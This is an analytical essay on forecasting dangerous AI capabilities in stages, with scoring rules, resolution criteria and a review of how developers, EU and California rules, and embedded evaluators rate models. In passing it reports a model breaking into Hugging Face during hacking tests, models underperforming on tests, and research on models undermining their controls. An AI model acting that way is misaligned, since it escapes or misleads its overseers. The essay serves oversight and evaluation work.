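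Other tests understate what models can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process in each attempt, so a richer attacker might have got better results. It also failed to complete a test on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office computers it had to get through first, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

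Elicitation explains why the model in *ABC-Bench* did better in a real laboratory than in a simulation. In the laboratory, researchers kept showing the model its errors until its instructions ran, whereas in the simulation it had to check its own work and often didn't do so thoroughly. A determined attacker would behave more like the laboratory researchers.

People can also supply whatever a model lacks. A test in September 2025 might well have found that Claude couldn't run an espionage campaign entirely alone, but that result would have been irrelevant because the attackers made a few decisions themselves. A novice in biology has the reverse problem, because the model may give the right answer but the novice can't recognise it or carry it out.

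### How far the pattern carries over

The dates for the three kinds of capability look like this:

| Stage | Cyberattack | Biology | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | No clear date | By June 2025 | Hardly applies |
| 2. Single steps | October 2024 | June 2026 | 2026 |
| 3. Whole task in a realistic test | April 2026 | Not with models of mid-2025 | Summer 2026 |
| 4. First documented case | September 2025 | None known | July 2026 |
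| 5. Repeated real-world use | September 2026 | None known | Summer 2026, during hacking tests |

The valley of death seems to be short or absent in cyberattack. Attackers used models before they were reliable products, and the state-sponsored group used one that couldn't do the whole job. Biology still has a wide gap between written tests and practical success, as we would expect given the cost and difficulty of laboratory work. In loss of control there was hardly any gap, because the models already had computers, hacking tools and a task, and only the test environment's isolation separated them from real systems.

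Defenders have done better than expected at patching software. Software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate in the months after June 2026, with AI helping to find them, and the NCSC's "marked rise" in attacks began only in September. But other companies still have to install the fixes, and Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't reliable enough yet.

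The stages also came out of order. Late testing can cause this, as late paperwork did for some nuclear weapon components. But the espionage campaign would probably have come before stage 3 even if testing had been prompt, because people working with AI could do things that AI couldn't do alone. So the lack of a successful full test is weak evidence that real harm is still far off.

These cases don't give a reliable transition time. The three domains get attention because people already worried about them, and the best-known cases are the ones where something went wrong. A capability that reached stage 2 and never led to harm would be easy to overlook. For example, AI can generate propaganda at scale, but CSIS argues that actually influencing politics is still difficult because it also requires an audience.

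There are also far too few cases for an average. Suppose the wait between a whole simulated attack and repeated real-world use has the same chance of ending each month, so that the chance of it lasting no more than t months is

1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average wait. We have seen one wait, of five months. The 95% confidence interval for m then runs from 1.4 months to more than 16 years. Biology can't narrow this range much, because its wait started from a different stage and hasn't ended.

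## How to write and score a forecast in stages

There are too few past cases to show when the next dangerous AI capability will arrive, so forecasters must rely heavily on judgement. Several groups have now scored such judgements. Most forecasters expected AI to pass tests later than it did, sometimes by many years, but a panel that predicted the result of a laboratory experiment overestimated AI.

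### How well people have forecast AI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about AI and biological weapons. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. Most participants predicted that it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025.

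The error mattered because the same experts expected the risk of an epidemic to rise if AI could match the top team. Their median estimate for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. Most of them thought this was at least five years away, but it happened within months.

FRI also asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025, in which novices attempted three core tasks with or without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians for the share of novices who would complete all three:

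| Who forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best and were furthest from the result. With groups this small, the ranking could be partly luck.

General surveys of AI progress show mostly the first kind of error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends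 the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

A survey of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, produced more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. But for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

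The 2026 results so far look like the earlier ones. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those prize problems in September 2026. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over the previous 18 months AI company leaders were almost the only people whose forecasts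 had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had given the mathematics result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### Errors that stages would have exposed sooner

People could have learned that the forecasts were too slow before a model beat the top team of virologists, because models' scores on the same test had been rising for over a year. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert virologist. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75% of the virologists, and o3 beat 94%. A forecast with stages at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles would already have been two stages behind when FRI sent out its survey, though someone would have had to test those models promptly to notice.

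The Olympiad's medal levels already provide stages. A Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level in July 2024, a year before AI reached gold. A forecaster who had given gold a 2.3% chance should have revised that figure the same day.

Forecasting in stages would also have separated two opposite errors in biology. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on the written test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Someone who had forecast only that "AI makes bioweapons much easier" could have made both errors and still thought the forecast was about right.

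Stages wouldn't have helped much with the Millennium problem. Todd followed the intermediate scores, but thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. If a forecaster misjudges the distance between two stages, seeing an AI system pass the first gives little warning about the second.

### Writing the stages

Some people already publish forecasts in stages. Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the Forecasting AI Futures blog post *AI and Biological Risk* gave a median date for each of four thresholds. The author thought AI could already help experts obtain known biological weapons, and would be able to help novices do so by late 2025, help experts develop new weapons by late 2026, and help novices develop new ones by early 2028.

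The forecast's stages are real and dated, but it is unclear whether the second arrived on time. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, met OpenAI's definition of meaningful help for novices. The laboratory trial found no significant help from the models of mid-2025. Both could be right, because the forecast doesn't specify a test. The author saw this problem and asked what "significant support" even means.

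A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. The criteria below are for an example cyberattack forecast of when models that anyone can download will be able to take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra took over this network in the AI Security Institute's tests, but Astra is available only through OpenAI, which can block misuse.

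| Stage | Resolution criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | No downloadable model has met any of the criteria below |
| 2 | A downloadable model takes over the whole network at least once |
| 3 | A downloadable model takes it over in at least half of its runs, with at least ten runs |
| 4 | A downloadable model meets the stage 3 criterion while a human security team defends the network |

Assume that stage 1 was the position on 1 December 2026, when the institute published its result. The forecaster still has several details to settle:

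- **The version of the test.** If the institute corrects the configuration mistake in Zero Energy, the test becomes harder, so the criterion should name the version that counts.
- **The effort.** A model might fail with a budget of $50 a run and succeed with $500. The criterion should set a minimum budget and require testers to switch off the model's safeguards, which anyone who downloads a model can try to remove.
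- **The date.** The day a result is published is easy to check. The model may have had the ability for months by then, so anyone planning safeguards has to subtract the delay.
- **What happens if nobody runs the test.** Counting this as "No" would reward forecasters who expected little progress, whatever the models could do. It is better to cancel the question and record that nobody ran the test.

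"At least half of its runs" refers to the observed result. A model that succeeds in five of ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so a stronger claim would need more runs.

### When the definition changes

One question in the survey of 421 people shows why these details matter. It asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model that reached High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The median forecast was 30%. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework and replaced that category with a narrower one for biology and chemistry. In May 2025 Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they would rule the question "ambiguous". The final results, which they wrote up with Epoch AI, count it as a Yes.

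Either ruling is defensible, but they lead to very different scores. Two similar questions in the survey, on cybersecurity (median forecast 60%) and on models acting by themselves (65%), clearly resolved yes. Under the squared-error score, where lower is better, those forecasts score 0.16 and 0.12. If the biology forecast counts, it scores 0.49 and the average of the three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14, which looks fairly skilful. A sentence written in 2024 about what to do if OpenAI changed its categories would have settled which ruling to use.

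Scott Alexander, who writes about forecasting, complains that prediction markets are always "gaming resolution criteria" at their users' expense. Scoring can also go wrong without bad faith, when forecasters revise their estimate of the baseline. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. The project found that AI was speeding up software research less than it had predicted, mainly because it had since revised its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Anyone who forecasts a change should therefore fix the baseline as well as the target.

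### From transition times to dates

The forecaster now needs a probability for each stage by each date, and can start with transition times. Downloadable models have recently lagged by four to seven months in hacking tests, which suggests a median wait of six months for stage 2. That lag may not last, so the forecast needs a wide spread around the median.

A lognormal distribution suits this kind of wait. The logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution, so the time itself can't be negative, and a few waits are very long, as they were for NASA's technologies. The chance that the transition happens within t months is

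P(T ≤ t) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / s)

where m is the median, s is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With a median of 6 months and s = 1, about two-thirds of waits last between 2.2 and 16 months. For 12 months, (ln 12 − ln 6) / 1 is 0.69, and Φ(0.69) is about 0.76. So there is a 76% chance that a downloadable model takes over the network within a year. The 90th percentile is 6 × e^1.28, or about 22 months.

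Stages 3 and 4 need their own waits. Suppose the forecaster gives medians of 9 months from stage 2 to 3 and 14 months from stage 3 to 4, again with s = 1. These figures are guesses, and nobody has enough cases to do much better. The total time to a later stage has no simple formula, but a computer can draw a random wait for each step, add them up, repeat this thousands of times and count how often the total is short enough. The results are roughly:

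| Chance of reaching | By 1 June 2027 | By 1 December 2027 | By 1 October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| Stage 3 | 7% | 29% | 60% |
| Stage 4 | under 1% | 3% | 20% |

Adding the medians would have put stage 3 at 15 months, but the chance of reaching it by then is only about 40%.

The table has to pass two checks. Probabilities can't fall along a row, because a stage reached by June is still reached in December. They also can't rise down a column, because each stage requires the one above it, so stage 4 can't be more likely than stage 3. This simulation passes both checks automatically, but people who answer the questions one at a time can easily fail them.

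The second check works only if the later stage requires the earlier one. Criminals could carry out a real break-in even if no downloadable model had passed any of these tests, because people can do the parts that the model can't, as the spies did in 2025. A question about real attacks should therefore be separate from the ladder, with its own probabilities, rather than stage 5.

The simulation also treats the waits as independent. Better chips or a new training method would probably shorten all of them, and a ban on publishing strong models would lengthen them all. Linking the waits makes both very early and very late dates for stage 4 more likely. The lognormal distribution assumes that the transition happens eventually. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will would multiply the 76% by 0.8, which gives 61%.

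The forecast should change as time passes. If no downloadable model has taken over the network by 1 June 2027, the half of the original probability assigned to a takeover by that date is ruled out. The chance of a takeover in the next six months is then 0.256 / 0.50, or about 51%.

### Waits that haven't ended

Leaving out waits that are still going on makes the median too short. They can enter the estimate through the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the data for a given median:

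L(m) = product of f(t) over finished waits × product of (1 − F(c)) over unfinished waits

Here f(t) is the probability density for a wait of t months, and 1 − F(c) is the chance that a wait lasts longer than the c months elapsed so far. The best estimate is the median that maximizes L.

Suppose downloadable models matched three earlier hacking abilities after 3, 5 and 8 months, and haven't yet matched two others after 10 and 14 months. With s fixed at 1, the three finished waits alone give a median of 4.9 months, and including the two unfinished waits raises it to 9.3. The median rises because a wait of more than 14 months has only about a 15% chance if the median is 4.9 months, but a 34% chance if it is 9.3. Including the unfinished waits also lowers the chance of a match within a year from 81% to 60%.

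This assumes that the unfinished waits are comparable to the finished ones. If nobody has tested a downloadable model on one of the two abilities for ten months, the wait may have ended without anyone noticing.

### Scoring the result

On 1 October 2028 the forecaster gives a 90% chance that at least stage 2 has been reached, 60% for at least stage 3 and 20% for stage 4. Subtracting each figure from the one before, starting from 100%, gives the chance that each stage is the highest reached: 10% for stage 1, 30% for stage 2, 40% for stage 3 and the remaining 20% for stage 4.

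The ranked probability score measures how far this was from what happened. It adds up the probabilities from the lowest stage, does the same for the outcome, and sums the squared gaps:

RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Fₖ is the forecast probability that the highest stage is k or lower, and Oₖ is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose the outcome is stage 3, and a more sceptical forecaster had said 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1:

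| Highest stage is at most | Outcome | First forecast | Squared gap | Sceptic's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 0.21 | | 1.01 |

Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster wins easily. Someone who knew nothing and gave every stage a probability of 0.25 would have scored 0.375, and someone who was certain of no change would have scored 2. Organisers should publish simple benchmarks like these, along with one that extends the past trend, because the participants in FRI's tournament did no better than such rules.

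The ranked probability score adds up the probabilities from stage to stage because the stages have an order. For example, one forecaster might give stage 2 a 60% chance and stage 3 a 40% chance, while another gives the 60% to stage 1 instead. If the outcome is stage 3, both get 0.72 under a plain squared-error score over the four stages. Under the ranked probability score, the first gets 0.36, because the 60% was only one stage off, and the second gets 0.72.

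This scoring rule also rewards honesty. If someone believes an event has a 30% chance, stating 30% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while stating either 10% or 50% gives 0.25. The same holds at each boundary between stages, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by stating probabilities they don't believe.

The score gives every boundary equal weight and penalises errors of the same size equally in either direction. A company deciding on safeguards would much rather have a warning that comes too early than one that comes too late. It can allow for that preference by acting even when the forecast probability is low. Building the preference into the score, for example by penalising late warnings twice as much, could lead forecasters to exaggerate.

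One outcome can't show who is the better forecaster. If the highest stage had turned out to be stage 1, the sceptic would have scored 0.21 and the first forecaster 1.21. The nine probabilities in the forecast aren't independent tests either, because one unusually good downloadable model could make most of them look too low at once. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a squared-error score rewards probabilities that match how often events happen, and higher probabilities for events that happen than for those that don't. Measuring either quality takes dozens of questions on different capabilities.

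But scoring can start early. If a downloadable model has reached stage 2 by 1 June 2027, the forecast for that date scores about 0.25, and the forecaster can learn from that score 16 months before the final deadline.

### Whether accountability improves forecasts

Philip Tetlock, who later led the research that identified superforecasters, tested with Jae Il Kim whether people judge better when they have to justify their judgements. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), they had people read someone's answers to part of a personality test and predict the rest. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their impressions made more accurate predictions and were less overconfident. Those who learned this only after reading the answers didn't benefit, presumably because they had already made up their minds.

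That is process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a judgement. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for whether they were right. Psychologists long suspected that outcome accountability made judgement worse by making people defensive about a result they couldn't control. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither.

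Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the difference grew over the ten months. Forecasters under process accountability had to explain themselves and shared more useful knowledge, which made the people who read their explanations more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes.

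The AI survey is good evidence for asking forecasters to publish reasons with their probabilities. Only a few dozen of its 421 participants explained their Cybench forecasts, but Epoch AI used those explanations to work out what had gone wrong. Many hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

Keeping score also helps identify which forecasters to listen to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a four-year tournament, sponsored by American intelligence agencies, that identified people and methods that did much better than the baselines. It also describes an experiment on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. So the best political forecasters aren't necessarily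 the best AI forecasters, though superforecasters were the most accurate group in forecasting the laboratory trial.

It is less clear how well these findings apply to AI developers. The people in the experiments had nothing to gain from one answer over another. A company that forecasts its own model's hacking ability may have to pay for safeguards if it gives a high probability, so it may accept a slightly worse score to avoid that expense.

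### "Nobody can know the date"

Some of the people most worried about AI think forecasting its arrival is hopeless. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the risk of extinction from AI, gives the example of Leo Szilard. He was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and in 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the American government, but he could not have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The page also shows how much AI forecasts move. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033.

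That is a strong argument against relying on a single date for a distant and loosely defined event, but a weaker one against giving probabilities for nearer events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. On the whole, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some very consequential areas were systematically off. AI may be one of those areas, given the record so far. But forecasters can correct an error that keeps going in the same direction, and Todd's forecasts improved once he stopped assuming that progress would slow down again.

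Szilard's case also has stages. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago in December 1942, and anyone who knew about it could have forecast the date of the bomb much more precisely. Few people knew, because the project was secret. AI forecasters have the same problem when a company tests a model and doesn't publish the result.

A forecast can be useful even when the date is very uncertain. In the example, the middle 80% of the distribution for stage 2 runs from 1.7 to 22 months. A hospital that needs four months to strengthen its network can still calculate that it has a 34% chance of being too late even if it starts immediately. If it will accept only a 10% chance, it has to finish in less than two months. The page on Szilard reaches much the same practical conclusion, that people have to act before they know the date. With probabilities, they can also estimate how much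 each month of delay adds to the risk.

### Meeting the criterion and missing the danger

The other common objection to a precise criterion is that forecasters will study the test and forget what it was for, and developers may train their models to pass it. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise their model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test.

In the 2025 survey, some forecasters gave low numbers because they expected companies to keep quiet about high Cybench scores. They were forecasting publicity rather than what models could do. The best remedy is to have an outside body run the test on every leading model, so that the result doesn't depend on what companies disclose. If that is impossible, the forecaster can give two probabilities, one for a model having the ability and one for somebody reporting it. Only the second can be scored, but a large gap between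 them means that silence is weak evidence that models lack the ability.

The harder problem is that a model can pass every test in a ladder without much harm following, or cause harm without passing. Forecasters can deal with this openly by making a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of harm if a certain stage is reached. One example is FRI's estimate that the risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for more of these. The median forecaster put the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.7% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and at 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. Forecasts like these put the link between the test and the danger on record, so people can argue about it. METR (2025) tried something similar in a pilot where 8 experts and 10 superforecasters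 forecast the effects on society if AI reached certain milestones in automating AI research.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check. Nobody can score them if the condition never comes true, and even when it does, a correct forecast of a 1% yearly risk will usually be followed by a year without an outbreak. People may also not react to a stage as they said they would. In the first FRI study, the median expert said that an AI matching the top virologists would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. When FRI questioned the 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial, o3 had already matched the top virologists, but the median estimate was still 0.3%. FRI used different panels and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the estimates don't clearly contradict each other. They do suggest that a company should decide what it will do at each stage before a model gets there, while the stage still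 seems alarming.

Readers also can't tell from forecasters' accuracy on tests whose view of the larger danger to trust. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

Cheaper forecasts should make it easier to cover more of the danger. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that hiring superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An organisation could now get probabilities for fifty different tests and incidents instead of five, which would make it much harder for a developer to train for all of them. It is still unclear whether AI is equally good at conditional forecasts.

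## Who assigns the level and what follows from it

Contractors gain by overstating how ready a technology is, because a higher level helps them win the next contract. An AI developer can have the opposite incentive, because a higher level for a dangerous capability brings delays, stricter security and monitoring that uses computing power. Most of what NASA and the Pentagon have learned about keeping raters honest concerns raters who are too optimistic, so it may not help much with developers who would prefer a low rating.

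Publicity can give developers the opposite motive, to rate their models too high. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is very capable, which may impress investors and interest governments that want hacking tools. Treating Astra as Critical was a burden for OpenAI, but by announcing it the company also publicized how good Astra was. The two motives don't reliably cancel out, so nobody can correct developers' ratings by adding a level to each.

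### Rules that help the wrong rater

Readiness scales, including those adapted to AI, have several rules against optimism. The same rules make things easier for someone who wants a low rating:

| Rule | A rater who wants a high level | A rater who wants a low level |
|---|---|---|
| No level without a documented test | Has to run the test | Can avoid the level by not running it |
| Results have to agree with predictions | Can't count a lucky success | Can dismiss a success that nobody expected |
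| In doubt, choose the lower level | Can't round up | Can round down |
| A system takes the level of its least mature part | Can't hide a weak part | Can point to one thing the model does badly |

The rule about predictions would be especially harmful. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and an unexpected break-in is a reason to rate a model higher.

Assessors can fix most of this by reversing the burden of proof, so that a model counts as having reached a level until tests rule it out. OpenAI did this voluntarily in August, when it tightened security because it couldn't rule out Critical. The reversal also gives developers a reason to test, since only testing can lower a rating. Taken literally, it would start every new model at the top level, so assessors would need a quick way to clear the harmless ones. For example, a model that can't exploit a known flaw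 in old software is very unlikely to take over a well-defended network.

The reversed rule also has a weakness, because the developer benefits when a model fails a test. One success proves that a model can do something, but a model may fail only because the testers didn't try very hard.

### How an honest rating comes out too low

Ratings can also be too low unintentionally, usually because of weak elicitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes one precaution, running capability tests at the model's maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". OpenAI tests everyday safety, such as how the model handles conversations about mental health, at the lowest effort, because that is how most people use it. Both choices are sensible, and they show that a model's score depends on what the testers want to know.

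Testing a model with maximum effort gives an upper bound on its capabilities only for the setup its developer tested. Attackers might exceed that bound by writing better software to direct the model, paying for far more attempts, or retraining a model they have downloaded.

Short testing periods cause a similar error. Suppose evaluators have a week with a model, and it fails all 20 of the break-in attempts they have time to run. Its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 failures, and 1% is enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

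At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Failed runs may cost more, because the model keeps going until it reaches the limit, but a company that trains frontier models can easily afford them. Time is often scarcer than money, especially if the release date is already fixed.

A model may also do less in a test than it is able to, which makes any rating based on failures less certain.

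Even an accurate rating can come too late, because outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company as well as the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere staff use it.

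A low rating would therefore be more convincing if the assessors published how they reached it: the number of attempts, the budget for each, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were off, and whether its results were still improving when the budget ran out. "Not shown in 300 attempts, with no improvement after the first $100" is much stronger evidence of a low level than "not shown" alone.

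### Europe's duty to estimate dates

The European Union already asks developers for something close to a staged forecast. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for models that pose "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm to public safety. Signing is voluntary, and following the code isn't conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the law.

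Each signatory writes a safety framework with its own risk tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would need. For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 also requires signatories to estimate when they will "have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached". The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

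The developer rates its own models. It sends the complete framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, within five business days of confirming it. The developer has to reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that its models' risks aren't acceptable. Every update needs a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. If the developer publishes the explanation, it would help forecasters deal with thresholds that change as models approach them.

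The estimate is only partly accountable as a forecast. It has a date, but the probability is optional. The company defines the tiers and decides when a model has reached one, although the AI Office can question its decision. Measure 1.1 doesn't require anyone to compare the estimate with what happened. If a company wrote "between 2027 and 2031", it would be years before anyone could show that it was wrong. If it wrote "20% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030", the first probability could be scored in January 2028.

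The public may never see these estimates, because the AI Office has to protect confidential information. The *Code of Practice* also treats what companies tell the office about future developments as "subject to change". That is fair, since plans change, but a company could keep revising its date until the model arrived. The AI Office could address both problems by asking for probabilities on fixed dates, keeping the original answers confidential for a year or two, and then publishing them with accuracy scores. This would add little work, because companies already have to produce the estimates.

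The duty can also leave a developer with nothing to estimate once its model reaches the highest tier. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, which Astra has already reached. A developer that used those levels as its tiers would have no higher tier to estimate when the next stage mattered most.

### Trust but verify in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, also leaves the rating to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how the state should carry out the law. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

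Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It sets no levels of its own, but its disclosures and incident reports help forecasters work out when a capability moved from tests to real harm.

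The state still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks must be and how to sort through incident reports. The Carnegie group also wants California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Until then, a company could rate a model too low, and the state might not have the staff or the tests to notice.

Skilled people are scarce and move between employers. Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses these moves, and none of them is improper, but assessors who may soon want a job at the company they are assessing have a reason to be lenient.

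California has also passed two laws on outside checks. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, which is set for 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors a year later. OpenAI's models went from High to possibly Critical in cyberattack within six months, so several generations of models may come out before either law has much effect.

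A bill in Congress would go further. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the federal government would license independent verifiers, and every very large frontier developer would have to hire one. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

That may not outweigh the incentive to rate a model too low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest rating would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $300 million, and that the developer sees a 30% chance that someone will discover a false rating after 100 days. If the false rating counts as one violation, the expected fine is 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million, a tenth of what the developer saves. Even if discovery were certain, the fine would be only $100 million. Lawsuits and lost trust would add to the developer's losses, but a power to stop the release would probably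 deter a large company more than the fine.

Hiring the verifier also gives the developer some influence over it. The developer might replace a verifier that gives unwelcome ratings, unless the government assigns verifiers or makes them hard to replace.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It also includes "cool off periods", which presumably limit how soon assessors can take jobs at OpenAI.

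Apollo has the larger of the two projects with published details. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, in evaluations and when OpenAI's staff use them, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect such attempts. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

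Apollo also negotiated the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement. If Apollo reports that it found no problems, readers will be able to learn whether it looked everywhere or OpenAI withheld some of the evidence.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

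The assessors also have a different job from readiness reviewers. OpenAI says they will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they won't necessarily judge whether a model has reached High or Critical. Neither published plan describes anything OpenAI must do if the findings are bad. An assessor can publish a worrying result, which may embarrass the company into acting, but OpenAI still assigns the level and decides how to respond.

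Extending the pilot to capability ratings would be fairly simple. Before a test, OpenAI and an assessor could each record the level they expect the model to reach and their confidence, then rate the evidence separately afterwards. A few rounds would show how often they disagree and whether OpenAI's ratings are usually lower, which nobody outside the company can tell today.

### Government testing and official hazard levels

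Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to testing by the developer and by qualified outsiders. Microsoft argues that new frontier models may have unfamiliar abilities, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack.

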